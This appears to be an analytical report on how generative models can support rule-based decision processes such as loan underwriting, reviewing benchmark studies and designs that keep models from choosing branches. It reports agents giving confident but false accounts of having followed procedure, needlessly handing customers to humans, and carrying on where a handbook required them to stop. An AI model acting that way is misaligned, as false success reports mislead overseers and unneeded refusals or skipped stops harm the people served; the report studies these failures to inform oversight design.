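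Another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed to apply a date limit. Its handbook required laboratory results no more than six months old, and the result on file was one day too old. The date was in the file's name, but the agent sent the request to the insurer without opening the result, then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure."

A third agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to apply a company policy that required a manager to approve any unresolved item above $5,000. A junior analyst had approved their own item of $7,500. The agent looked up who had posted the approval, but in its later reasoning it mistook the analyst's user number for the financial controller's and cleared the item.

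Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, so reviewers who read the agent's summary instead of the file would miss these errors. Vasudevan and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed a case was complete, 32% came from runs that hadn't reached all the required outcomes.

### Three ways to lose a chain of rules

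*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning without the added difficulty of tool use. It gave 11 models a written scenario, a question and 200 rules, five of which were needed for the answer. Another model marked the answers out of 100, using a scoring guide for each of the 96 questions. The highest average was 53.8 when the five rules came from the same kind of document and 50.3 when they came from different kinds. The study switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so current models in normal use would probably do better.

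The first type is a missed rule. In one scenario, a model applied several rules about a plan's exposure but missed rule 117, which turns their results into definite premium and funding obligations, so it described the obligations as pending. A lender's model would make the same error if it correctly noted a new customer's debt-to-income ratio of 45% but never applied row 3 of the decision table, and reported that the loan limit was still undecided.

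A misused exception can reverse the answer completely. In another scenario, unpaid fees earned interest unless the parties had a written forbearance agreement, meaning a promise to hold off collecting the debt. The correct reasoning has four steps:

1. Unpaid fees earn interest by default.
2. A written forbearance agreement that is in effect stops the interest.
3. The parties have only an email promising to send a draft later, so no agreement is in effect.
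4. The exception doesn't apply, and the fees earn interest.

The model found the right rule and identified that there was no written agreement, but it applied the exception backwards and answered that the fees earned no interest. Across all the models, rules with exceptions had the lowest rate of correct use, at 34.6%.

In the last scenario, a model failed to carry a conclusion forward. Rule 83 established that a corrected disclosure ruled out any notification or escalation. This should have affected how the model applied rules 54 and 68, which dealt with documenting an invention and amending an agreement, but the model treated the disclosure as settled and considered the later rules separately. The error is hard to notice because each step looked plausible. In the loan example, a model might find that a payslip shows an income of $3,000 instead of $4,000, but still calculate the debt-to-income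 ratio from $4,000.

Longer chains made such errors more likely. The average score was 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps, 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four. Even among answers that cited all five necessary rules, 66% misapplied at least one rule they cited.

### Reading rules and running them

Models might do better with rules written as code. Klein and Hoffart, researchers at the software company SAP, tested this in *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026). They gave GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 the structure of an order database, the code and tables that defined its rules, and 100 versions of the data, half of which broke a rule. The rules required, for example, that an order's total match its items after discounts and tax, and that its status change only in certain ways.

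GPT-5.5 rejected all 50 legal versions with the default prompt, with more reasoning, and with software that let it run its own database queries. Kimi-K2.6 accepted two of them. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy was 50%, the same as answering "illegal" every time.

With more reasoning, GPT-5.5 reported a forbidden change of status in every legal version. Klein and Hoffart mention one misreading that could explain this. The rules allow a new order to have "pending" as both its previous and its current status, because it has just entered the system. A model that misses this convention will falsely report a violation in any database that contains a new order.

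The researchers also turned the rules into seven database queries, and a simple classifier that used the results was right every time. This shows that the rules, which the models were also given, contained everything needed for a perfect score. It doesn't show that translating rules into queries is easy, because the queries were written by people who already understood the rules. The test also covered only two models and artificial data, and Klein and Hoffart call it a stress test of current methods.

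Agents had a similar problem with plain-English advice in the patient-advocacy cases, where Vasudevan and colleagues supplied a guide that explained when to obtain consent. Agents that opened the guide still had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that didn't.

When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps for each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could carry out a plan much more reliably than they could find one, and following branching rules requires finding the right sequence of steps.

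### When the model decides who gets a person

A lender could let its model choose the path for each case and call an underwriter when a case looks difficult. The model would then have to recognise which cases need a person, and models sometimes refer cases unnecessarily or miss ones they should refer.

Anand and colleagues tested agents on airline, retail and telecommunications tasks. The most common forbidden action was transferring the customer to a human when company policy told the agent to handle the request. There were 224 such failures in 3,960 attempts, so they affected at most 6% of attempts. That is frequent enough to matter, but they made up only 2% of all failed checks in the study, and most of the models were small.

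The agent made the opposite error in the dismissal and out-of-date laboratory result cases tested by Panavas and colleagues. In both, the handbook required the agent to stop and alert someone, but it carried on.

Unnecessary referrals and missed referrals have different consequences for the lender. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 applications belong with an underwriter. If the model also refers 6% of the other 8,000, underwriters get 480 unnecessary files, or 24% more work, and they will soon complain. If the model fails to refer 6% of the 2,000, 120 applicants don't get the human judgement they should have had. No underwriter sees those files, so nobody complains until an applicant appeals or an auditor happens to pick one.

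### The case for the models

The strongest reason to discount all these figures is that they are improving quickly. The best score on the handbook tasks rose from 21.9% in June 2026 to 36.2% in July. On the patient-advocacy cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, passed every check in 14.2% of runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August, did so in 29.8%. In CXBENCH, GPT-4o-mini followed the process and reached the right outcome in 2.5% of runs, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 15%. The newest models in any of these tests date from August, so a lender choosing a model in December should expect better results and measure them itself.

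Some of the graders are also too strict. The insurance ordering rule in CXBENCH comes from company workflow, and the cited regulations don't prescribe that order. Removing the rule raised one model's passes from 18 to 24 out of 120. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 20.83% to 0.83% when it could submit forms itself, instead of leaving this to software that first checked for the customer's confirmation. Most of that fall came from checks that penalised the model for submitting forms at all. Without those checks, the rate was 18.33%, too close to 20.83% to show a real difference.

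Anand and colleagues had to remove several bad checks by hand. In tasks based on a video game's medical guide, one check required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, although the guide listed other suitable foods.

Overly strict grading doesn't explain most of the failures, however. An expert reviewed 120 of the CXBENCH runs and agreed with 83 of the 87 failures that the language model had reported. The expert passed only 27 runs and the language model passed 33, so the automatic grader was slightly lenient overall. (The researchers used these same runs to refine the grader, which probably improved the agreement.)

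People break procedures too. Companies forbid employees to approve their own expenses because some would, and many clerks would obey a vice-president's email without checking the handbook. Vasudevan and colleagues have no human baseline, but they point out that their source cases record what the real advocates did, so someone could grade those advocates by the same rules. Without such a comparison, a score of 52.5% shows that an agent is unreliable, but not that it is less reliable than a busy employee.

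Even if clerks and models turned out to have equal error rates, their errors would be distributed differently. A clerk who misunderstands the consent form affects only their own files, and a colleague may notice. In the scooter case, all sixteen successful runs got the form wrong in the same way, even though they came from more than one model.

### What would be good enough?

How accurate a model needs to be depends on the stage and on what else could do the job. At stage two of the lender's waterfall, a rule engine already applies the decision table without error. A model that picked the right row 99% of the time would send 100 of 10,000 applicants down the wrong path, with no offsetting benefit. Stage one requires reading payslips in hundreds of layouts, and the realistic alternative to a model is a clerk. A model is good enough there if it does at least as well as the clerk on the same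 documents, or if it saves enough money to justify a few more errors.

The lender can calculate how many extra errors the savings would justify. Suppose the model saves $4 per application and each wrong income figure costs $800 on average, including the harm to applicants. The model is then worth using only if its error rate is less than 4/800, or 0.5 percentage points, above the clerk's. If the law requires consent or a notice, the lender can't trade breaches for savings, so it should leave those requirements out of the calculation and test them separately.

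A lender needs many test cases to show that a model's error rate is low. If the model makes no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the lender can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 error-free cases. A random sample of 600 would contain only about six cases of an exception that affects 1% of applicants, and a model could get that exception wrong every time and still score 99%. The lender needs to test each branch on enough cases of its own, including awkward ones such as a ratio of exactly 40%, and repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the rules change.

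## How can a generative model help without choosing the branch?

A generative model can do much of the work in a decision waterfall while something else picks each path. The table shows four ways to arrange this, which an organisation can combine. The imaginary lender already uses extraction at stage one.

| Design | The model's job | What picks the path | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
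| Extraction | Read facts from documents | Rule engine | Confirms a doubtful fact before the rules run |
| Rule drafting | Turn policy text into rules | Rule engine | Approves each rule before it goes live |
| Propose and check | Suggest an action | Fixed checks | Handles whatever the checks block |
| File preparation | Gather and summarise evidence | A person | Decides the case |

### Extraction: the model reads and the rules decide

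Models sometimes report facts that a document doesn't contain. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, guard against this by making the model quote its source. For the lender, their design has five steps:

1. The rule engine asks the model for one fact, such as the monthly income on a payslip.
2. The model returns the figure and the exact words it came from.
3. Ordinary software checks that those words appear in the document and contain the figure.
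4. A rule accepts the figure, or rejects it and records why.
5. The rule engine calculates the debt-to-income ratio and picks the path.

The human decision point comes just before the last step, when a person can correct the figure or supply one that the software rejected.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested a system of this kind, which their company is deploying, on 949 cases from a public set of legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8% right on its own. When the same model only extracted facts for a rule engine, the combination got 94.8% right. The gain was largest on a task about loan contracts, where the score rose from 16 to 27 out of 27. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, got 26 of those 27 right without the rule engine, so rule engines may improve accuracy less as models get better.

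The length of the procedure also matters. Handschuh and colleagues simulated intake interviews in which a model interpreted each answer and rules determined the next question. The decision was right in all 770 runs. A model that applied the rules itself was almost as accurate in interviews of up to 48 questions, but it was right in only 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. On a simple review of five clean documents, a model alone was right every time and cost less than half as much.

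Requiring quotes can lower a weak model's score. In another test by Handschuh and colleagues, an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% on extraction alone and 45% under the quote rule, because it often found the right value but quoted it badly.

### A correct rule with a wrong input

Suppose a lender's limit is a debt-to-income ratio of 43%, and an applicant earns $4,150 a month and has monthly debts of $1,850. The ratio is 1,850 / 4,150 = 44.6%, so the application fails. If the model misreads the income as $4,510, the rule is applied correctly to the wrong income, the ratio comes out as 41.0%, and the application passes.

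The quote check would catch this error on a digital payslip, because "4,510" appears nowhere in the text. On a photographed payslip, the check can miss the error if the text it uses comes from the same faulty reading. The check also fails if $4,510 is a real figure from the wrong line, such as last month's pay with overtime. Handschuh and colleagues accept that a plausible wrong value can pass every automatic check, and that catching it takes a second reader.

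The lender can't afford a second reader for every field in 10,000 applications, but most misreadings wouldn't change the branch. With debts of $1,850, the applicant passes with an income of at least 1,850 / 0.43, or about $4,302. A misreading changes the branch only if it puts the income on the wrong side of that figure. The lender should therefore send a field to a person when a plausible misreading would change the branch.

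The table applies this test to one common error, swapping two neighbouring digits.

| Income as read | Ratio | Income if two digits were swapped | Ratio then | Send to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,150 | 44.6%, fails | $4,510 | 41.0%, passes | Yes |
| $4,510 | 41.0%, passes | $4,150 | 44.6%, fails | Yes |
| $5,300 | 34.9%, passes | $3,500 | 52.9%, fails | Yes |
| $6,700 | 27.6%, passes | $7,600 or $6,070 | 24.3% or 30.5%, passes | No |

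The applicant at $5,300 still needs a check despite having a ratio well below the limit, so checking only applicants close to 43% isn't enough. The first row protects applicants from a wrongful refusal, just as the others protect the lender from a bad loan.

Besides swapping digits, a model might mistake pay before tax for pay after tax, or count a one-off bonus as regular income. The lender should build its list from errors that auditors find, because with a long list of imagined errors it would refer almost everybody. For example, if the list included the possibility that the model had doubled an applicant's income, every applicant with these debts who passed on a reading below about $8,600 would need a check.

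Each check is quick, since a clerk compares only one number with one payslip.

### Rule drafting: the model writes and a person approves

A model can turn the lender's policy into draft rules instead of reading applications. Software then tests the draft, a person approves or rejects it, and the rule engine runs the approved version. The model plays no part in live decisions, so a change in the model can't change anyone's result. This is an advantage because a model's performance can change over time. Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's score on one set of eligibility questions rose from 89.7% to 98.5% between March and April 2026, although the model's name and their prompt stayed the same.

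*Business as Rulesual* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models extract rules from text. It introduces BREX, a collection of 409 business documents in which experts marked 2,855 rules. Thirteen models had to find the parts of each rule, then work out whether one rule follows another, depends on its result or runs alongside it. The models averaged F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.91 (1 is perfect) for finding the parts of rules, and scored between 0.43 and 0.76 for identifying the connections between rules.

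The connections between rules matter because a model can state each rule correctly and still combine them wrongly. For example, it could copy rows 1 and 4 of the lender's stage-two table perfectly but apply the wrong one to an existing customer with a ratio of 55%.

BREX probably makes the task look easier than it is. Its documents average only seven rules, and Yang and colleagues left out exceptions and time limits. Exceptions gave models the most trouble in the RuleWeaver tests. But all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones should do better.

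Software can catch many drafting errors before a person sees them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which deals with rules about who may open which records, describes a check that looks for phrases such as "their own records" in the policy. If it finds one and the drafted rule doesn't require the reader to be the owner, the software sends the rule back to the model. Without the ownership condition, any patient could open any other patient's file.

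Fixed checks seem better than a second model at finding structural faults. When Handschuh and colleagues planted faults in sets of rules, fixed checks found all the structural ones. When a set of 64 rules included one that could never apply, models reviewing the set noticed it in only two or three cases out of ten.

Test cases catch other errors if someone chooses them well. In five runs by Handschuh and colleagues, a model drafted a rule from the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." Every run produced a rule that passed six hidden tests, although two needed a correction first. But a draft that wrongly said "500 francs or more" would pass unless one of the tests used exactly 500.

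The approver has to judge whether the rule matches the policy's meaning. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that drafted rules were close to human versions overall, but ambiguous wording could produce wrong or incomplete ones. The approver should therefore see the rule itself, not only the model's description of it. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments, the user sees the exact formal statement before it takes effect, and an engine computes the consequences. The lender could also list last month's applicants whose results would change under the new rule.

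A person who approves a rule isn't deciding any individual applicant's case, so the lender still needs referrals or appeals. A bad rule can do a lot of damage when it runs automatically, as when Michigan's rule-based MiDAS system wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud.

### Propose and check: the model suggests and fixed checks decide

Some tasks have too many possible actions for a table of rules to choose between them, but the organisation still knows which actions it must never allow. In these tasks, a model can propose an action for software to check. Suppose the lender's model proposes to pay $12,000 into an applicant's account. The software looks up the approved loan, finds it was for $10,000, and blocks the payment. It returns the reason to the model, which may try again a fixed number of times. If those attempts also fail, the case goes to a person, who can approve,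 change or reject the payment.

In the design by Handschuh and colleagues, the software also treats the model's report that it has finished as a proposal, and accepts it only if the records support it. This guards against the false reports of success that agents gave in the handbook tests.

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built an agent of this kind to answer business questions from a database. Rules determine whether a question is safe, whether the database covers it and whether each term in the question has a single meaning. If a user asks about "revenue" and the company defines two kinds, a rule makes the agent ask which one the user wants. The model helps interpret phrases and writes the database query, and software checks the query and its result.

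Lee compared a model with 7 billion parameters behind these rules with a 32-billion-parameter model that received the questions directly. These are the numbers of correct responses to 80 test questions:

| Type of question | Number | 7B model behind rules | 32B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Impossible to answer from the data | 16 | 7 | 0 |
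| Affected by a change in the database | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Asking for a forbidden action | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 43 | 24 |

The two systems tied on ordinary questions. The rules helped when the agent needed to ask, decline or notice that something had changed, and a waterfall should involve a person in those same situations. Lee also tried letting the small model choose between possible meanings instead of asking the user. This avoided a few needless questions but produced four times as many unjustified answers.

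The size of the advantage is uncertain. The 80 questions came from only ten templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the 95% interval for the 24-point difference ran from −12.5 to +56.2 points. The larger model also had no access to the company's definitions, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the rules and how much from better information. Lee had also seen some of the test material during development, and removed from the agent five phrases that could only have come from the test questions.

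During development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed the checks were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a separate validation set. In the final test, the agent answered 37 questions, 13 of which it should have queried or declined. It also declined 12 questions that it could have answered.

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) placed fixed checks at the points where one agent passes work to the next. The study tested them in 522 trials with planted errors, across six simulated workflows that included insurance claims and hospital triage. The software compared each handoff with a "contract", a file of limits and facts that the agents had to respect. In one insurance case, the agents arrived at a payout of €1,310 instead of the correct €810, and a check stopped the claim before payment. Such checks can also block good work.

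The first version of the study reported improvements in all six workflows. Elina withdrew that claim after an audit found that some of the scoring software had counted every halt as a success, even when the agents had done nothing wrong. A manual review of all 94 halts found that 58 stopped a real error, one was a proper request for help, and 35 (37%) were false alarms.

The corrected results depend on how one treats halts that no confirmed error explains. Scores rose by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and hardly changed in the sixth if these halts are excluded, but the checks made four of the six workflows worse if the halts count as failed work. Counting them as failed work suits a system that abandons a case when a check fails. If a person handles each blocked case, a false alarm takes some of that person's time, but the case can still go ahead.

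Faults in the checks caused all 35 false alarms. In eight, the software treated a legitimately empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing information. In four others, it compared a correct refusal to pay with the amount due on a valid claim. An organisation should therefore test its checks on correct cases as well as faulty ones. Elina suggests starting in a mode that only records problems, so that staff can see what the checks would have blocked.

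Fixed checks and models can also each catch problems that the other misses. For example, a rule can enforce the payment limit, while a model can detect a message that pressures a clerk to skip a phone call. Handschuh and colleagues report a hackathon project that paid an invoice only if both the model and the checks approved it, and held it otherwise. Of 300 synthetic invoices that the system should not have paid, the model alone paid 178, the checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On an earlier blind test, before the project's team added more checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests.

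### File preparation: the model gathers and a person decides

Rules can settle the clear cases and leave the rest to a person, with a model assessing the file for that person. In an example from Handschuh and colleagues, the rules accept one applicant to a master's programme and reject another, but can't settle a third, who has a degree from Bologna and a different English certificate. A model reads the third applicant's file and writes an assessment as a note for an admissions officer, who makes the decision. If the model fails to respond, the officer still gets the file.

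The rules determine which cases go to the officer, so it doesn't matter whether the model is well calibrated. Handschuh and colleagues have demonstrated the design but haven't measured how much it helps. Simpson and colleagues' company is piloting a similar arrangement in UK immigration work, where its system prepares eligibility assessments and solicitors decide.

The main danger is that the model's summary leaves something out, such as a letter on page 40 of the file ending the applicant's job. An underwriter who reads only the summary won't know about the letter. If the model instead picks out passages by number and software displays them word for word, the model can't invent or reword evidence. It can still miss the letter, so the underwriter needs easy access to the whole file and enough time to open it.

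### When the written rules run out

People who write rules can't foresee every case. The mortgage lender Homebridge Wholesale, for example, excuses a poor payment history only after a serious illness or the death of a wage earner. This rule would reject a borrower who missed three payments because a flood closed their workplace, although the flood seems just as good an excuse. The lender could add floods to the list, but the next borrower will have some other problem. A broader standard, such as "circumstances beyond the borrower's control", would cover all these cases. A rule engine can't apply that standard but a generative model can, which is a good argument for letting the model decide such cases.

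*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) supports this view. The study gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and the judge must choose between the laws of two states, one of which limits part of the damages to $250,000 instead of $750,000. Some versions of the case used a clear rule, which applied the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used a vague standard, which applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time under both, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

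However, the standard in this experiment was less vague than it sounds, because earlier cases had settled on the state where both people lived. The experiment shows that a model can apply a standard consistently once its meaning is clear, but it doesn't test cases where the meaning is unsettled. Posner and Saran also note that some judges may have been using the discretion the standard gave them, in which case their answers weren't errors.

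*Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that GPT followed legal rules and disregarded other facts that influenced human judges. That is a strength when those facts are irrelevant. But a hardship standard exists to let personal circumstances count, so the lender would have to test whether the model gives them enough weight. Posner doesn't expect models to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture from April 2026.

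The alternative is to send these cases to a person. People are slower and more expensive, and the experiment with judges suggests they can be very inconsistent. But an underwriter can phone the borrower, ask the employer for a letter, or tell a manager that the rule needs changing.

How much the model can help depends largely on whether the lender can test it. When a vague standard comes up often, the lender has a record of past decisions and can compare the model's answers with those of several experienced underwriters. A case nobody foresaw has no such record, so the lender can't know how accurate the model will be.

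A model can reasonably decide whether a case meets a standard when the standard comes up often, the model has matched experienced staff on past cases, and mistakes are small and easy to reverse. A retailer might let a model judge from photographs whether returned clothes show "more than normal wear". With 200,000 returns a year, paying a clerk $3 to inspect each photograph would cost $600,000. A customer who disagrees with the model can ask for a person to look again.

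A person should decide when the situation is new, when relevant facts are missing from the file, or when a mistake could make someone lose their home. Human review may also be inexpensive. If the lender gets 200 hardship claims a year and an underwriter spends an hour on each at $50 an hour, review costs $10,000 a year, slightly more than the $9,000 the lender loses on a single default.

Unforeseen cases don't always reach a person, however, because they often match an existing rule. The borrower whose workplace flooded matches the rule for refusal, and the rule engine can't detect that the rule's author never considered floods. A model could read each file before a refusal goes out and flag unusual circumstances for an underwriter. If a flag can only add a referral, a missed one leaves the borrower no worse off than under the rules alone, and a mistaken one takes a little of the underwriter's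 time. When the same circumstances keep coming up, the lender can add them to the written rule.

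## At which stage does a human check prevent the most harm?

Suppose a case passes through five stages, each of which handles 97% of cases correctly. If errors at different stages are independent, all five stages get it right 0.97⁵ = 85.9% of the time, and the other 14.1% of cases contain at least one error. If errors aren't independent, the share of cases with at least one error could be anywhere from 3% to 15%.

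In the imaginary lender's waterfall, only the applications that go to an underwriter pass through all five stages. With every stage at 97%, the errors spread like this:

| Route | Applications | Stages passed | Share with an error | Faulty files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined by the rules | 1,000 | 1, 2, 5 | 8.7% | 87 |
| Approved or refused on score | 7,000 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 11.5% | 803 |
| Decided by an underwriter | 2,000 | 1 to 5 | 14.1% | 283 |

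Files on the underwriters' route are the most likely to be faulty, but 890 of the 1,173 faulty files take the other two routes, where no person sees them.

The choice of stage matters more when stages differ in accuracy, as they usually do. Suppose stage one is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 99% of the time. Of the cases that pass through all five, 13.5% contain an error. A perfect check on stage one's work would cut that to 3.9%, while a perfect check on any other stage would cut it only to 12.7%.

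### Rules from the factory floor

Manufacturers faced this problem long before lenders did. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, looked for where to inspect, and what share of items to inspect at each point, to minimize the total cost of inspection and scrap. They showed that the cheapest plan always inspects either every item or none at each point. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, recounts that a 1986 survey by Raz covered later versions with several inspection stations and varying costs.

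A simple inequality explains the extreme answer. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the checker spots it × (cost if the error goes on − cost of fixing it now) > cost of the check

Suppose the lender's model misreads 3% of incomes, and a clerk who compares the figure with the payslip catches 80% of the mistakes. An uncaught mistake costs $800, including the harm to the applicant, and fixing one costs almost nothing. Each check then prevents 0.03 × 0.8 × $800 = $19.20 of harm on average. If a check takes the clerk two minutes and costs $1, checking every application is better than checking half of them, unless the lender can tell which ones are risky. It often can, so choosing cases within a stage is a separate question. Once the model's error rate falls below about 0.16%, the check costs more than the harm it prevents, and the lender should drop it.

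The usual working rules for placing inspections follow from the same inequality:

- Check after a stage that often goes wrong, because the chance of an error is high there.
- Check before an expensive stage, because the factory would otherwise spend the money on a faulty item.
- Check before an irreversible stage, because the cost of an error jumps once nobody can undo it.
- Check before a stage that hides faults, such as painting over a weld, because an inspector is less likely to spot them afterwards.

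A loan waterfall has all four kinds of stage. Reading documents is error-prone, and an underwriter's time is expensive. A refusal is hard to undo once the applicant has lost the house they wanted to buy. Errors are hard to notice when the debt-to-income ratio is calculated, because a misread income still gives a plausible ratio.

### A model of when to stop and check

AI agents usually carry out a whole task before the user sees anything. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, worked out when an agent should stop and ask instead. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most followed the same pattern, which takes four kinds of time:

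- Confirming: the user looks at the current result and judges whether it is right.
- Diagnosing: if it is wrong, the user goes back to the last confirmed step and inspects the following steps one by one until they find the first error.
- Correcting: the user tells the agent what went wrong.
- Redoing: the agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task from there is

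T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × d + k + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time to confirm once, d the time to diagnose one step, k the time to make one correction, and r the time to redo one step. In the paper, these times can differ from step to step. P is the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all right. F(m) is the chance that step m is the first to go wrong, and the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed everything up to step x, or the smallest value of T(x, j) over all possible places j for the next check.

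The user always spends time on the confirmation. If the result is right, they carry on from step j. If step m was the first error, they inspect m − i steps, explain the problem, wait while the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and carry on from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. The time for the agent's first run doesn't appear because it is the same wherever the checks are.

### Solving it backwards

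The best place for the next check depends on the best places for all the later ones. Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming, which starts at the last stage, where the answer is simple, and works backward.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps that succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. The example leaves out the time spent correcting, because the user has to explain every error no matter when they find it.

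Suppose the user has confirmed step 4. Only step 5 remains, and the user must check it. That takes one unit, and 15% of the time the user also spends one unit on diagnosis and one on redoing, and is then back in the same position:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 = 1.53

Now go back one step. Checking after step 4 and again after step 5 would take 2 × 1.53 = 3.06 units. A single check after both takes 2.39, so the agent shouldn't stop after step 4. Repeating the comparison back to the start gives the whole schedule:

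| Last confirmed step | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The user should therefore check after steps 2 and 5, which takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The first check comes right after the two weakest steps, as the factory rules recommend. If the user finds at that check that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check moves to after step 3.

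Workflows with more accurate steps need fewer checks. If each of the five steps succeeded 97% of the time, a single check at the end would take 2.1 units, and adding one after step 2 would raise that to 2.7. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they succeeded 99% of the time.

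### What happened when people used it

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The average time was 228.9 seconds with the model's checks, down from 264.7 seconds with only the final check (13.54%). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

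Intermediate checks reduced the time most when the agent went wrong early, by about 29%, compared with about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, they added 4.5% to the time because the earlier checks had found nothing.

The 13.54% probably overstates the average saving, because the comparison covered only tasks with an error and left out the one error-free task each participant did. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, the agent would finish about a third of tasks without an error, and extra checks on those tasks would only add time.

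The number of checks also seems to matter more than their exact positions. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with schedules that placed checks at random. Theirs was only slightly faster than the best of these, which used about the same number of checks.

The model makes several assumptions that a lender should look at before borrowing it:

- Every output is clearly right or wrong.
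- The user doesn't know the task well, so they diagnose from the last confirmed step onwards.
- An early error spoils the steps that follow.
- The user recognises an error when they see one.
- Once the user has confirmed a step, everything before it is right.

The last two assumptions can fail together. In five of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the participant failed to identify an error. If a user wrongly confirms step 2, the model treats steps 1 and 2 as settled, so a later diagnosis begins at step 3 and can't find the real cause. An intermediate check can therefore do damage if the reviewer approves things too easily, and any estimate of how often reviewers do that should be based on evidence.

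### When one check at the end is cheaper

Economists have made a stronger case for leaving out intermediate checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can hand several consecutive steps to AI as a "chain". An employee checks only the output of the last step, and if it is wrong the AI repeats the whole chain. If one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time is

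t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time to do it by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2, and only step 3 is quicker with AI. Step 2, for instance, takes 6 units of time by hand but 3.5 / 0.3 = 11.7 with AI, while step 3 takes 4 / 0.9 = 4.4 with AI. The total is then 35.4. If the AI instead does all three steps and the employee checks only the last, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. This is much faster even though the chain fails about three times in four, because each failure adds only four units of checking time.

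Checking only at the end is worthwhile when the final check is quick, a failed attempt does no harm, and the chain removes expensive checks or manual work along the way. Demirer and colleagues also compared their theory with data on how people use AI and found that the steps AI carries out tend to be adjacent. Firms evidently have good commercial reasons to remove the checks between steps.

The calculation assumes that the employee notices every failure. If the employee instead misses one in ten, then of every 1,000 attempts by the three-step chain, about 257 succeed and 743 fail, and the employee wrongly accepts 74 of the failures. About 22% of the accepted work is then wrong, compared with about 1% when a person does steps 1 and 2 correctly and the same employee checks step 3. The chain still cuts the time by more than half, but that doesn't justify the extra errors if each one is a wrongful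 refusal.

Retrying also has to be harmless, which is true when an agent redrafts a letter but not when it sends the letter again.

### Checks that look in the wrong place

Software can easily check whether an output has the right format, so organisations may count this as the early check. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) tested how much such a check catches. Their system lets an operator use ordinary language to change how robots sort surgical instruments. A language model turns the request into structured settings, and a digital twin (a computer simulation of the robots) tests them before the operator decides whether to adopt them.

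All 12 outputs checked for structure passed, but 13 of the 27 cases checked for meaning failed. The two checks covered different sets of cases, so these results don't show how many of the 12 well-formed outputs had the wrong meaning. In a smaller test that checked the same outputs for both, three models each answered the same request three times. All nine outputs had a valid structure, but only two had the right meaning. Of the other seven, four applied a target for one production line to all four lines, and three asked for clarification that the researchers thought unnecessary.

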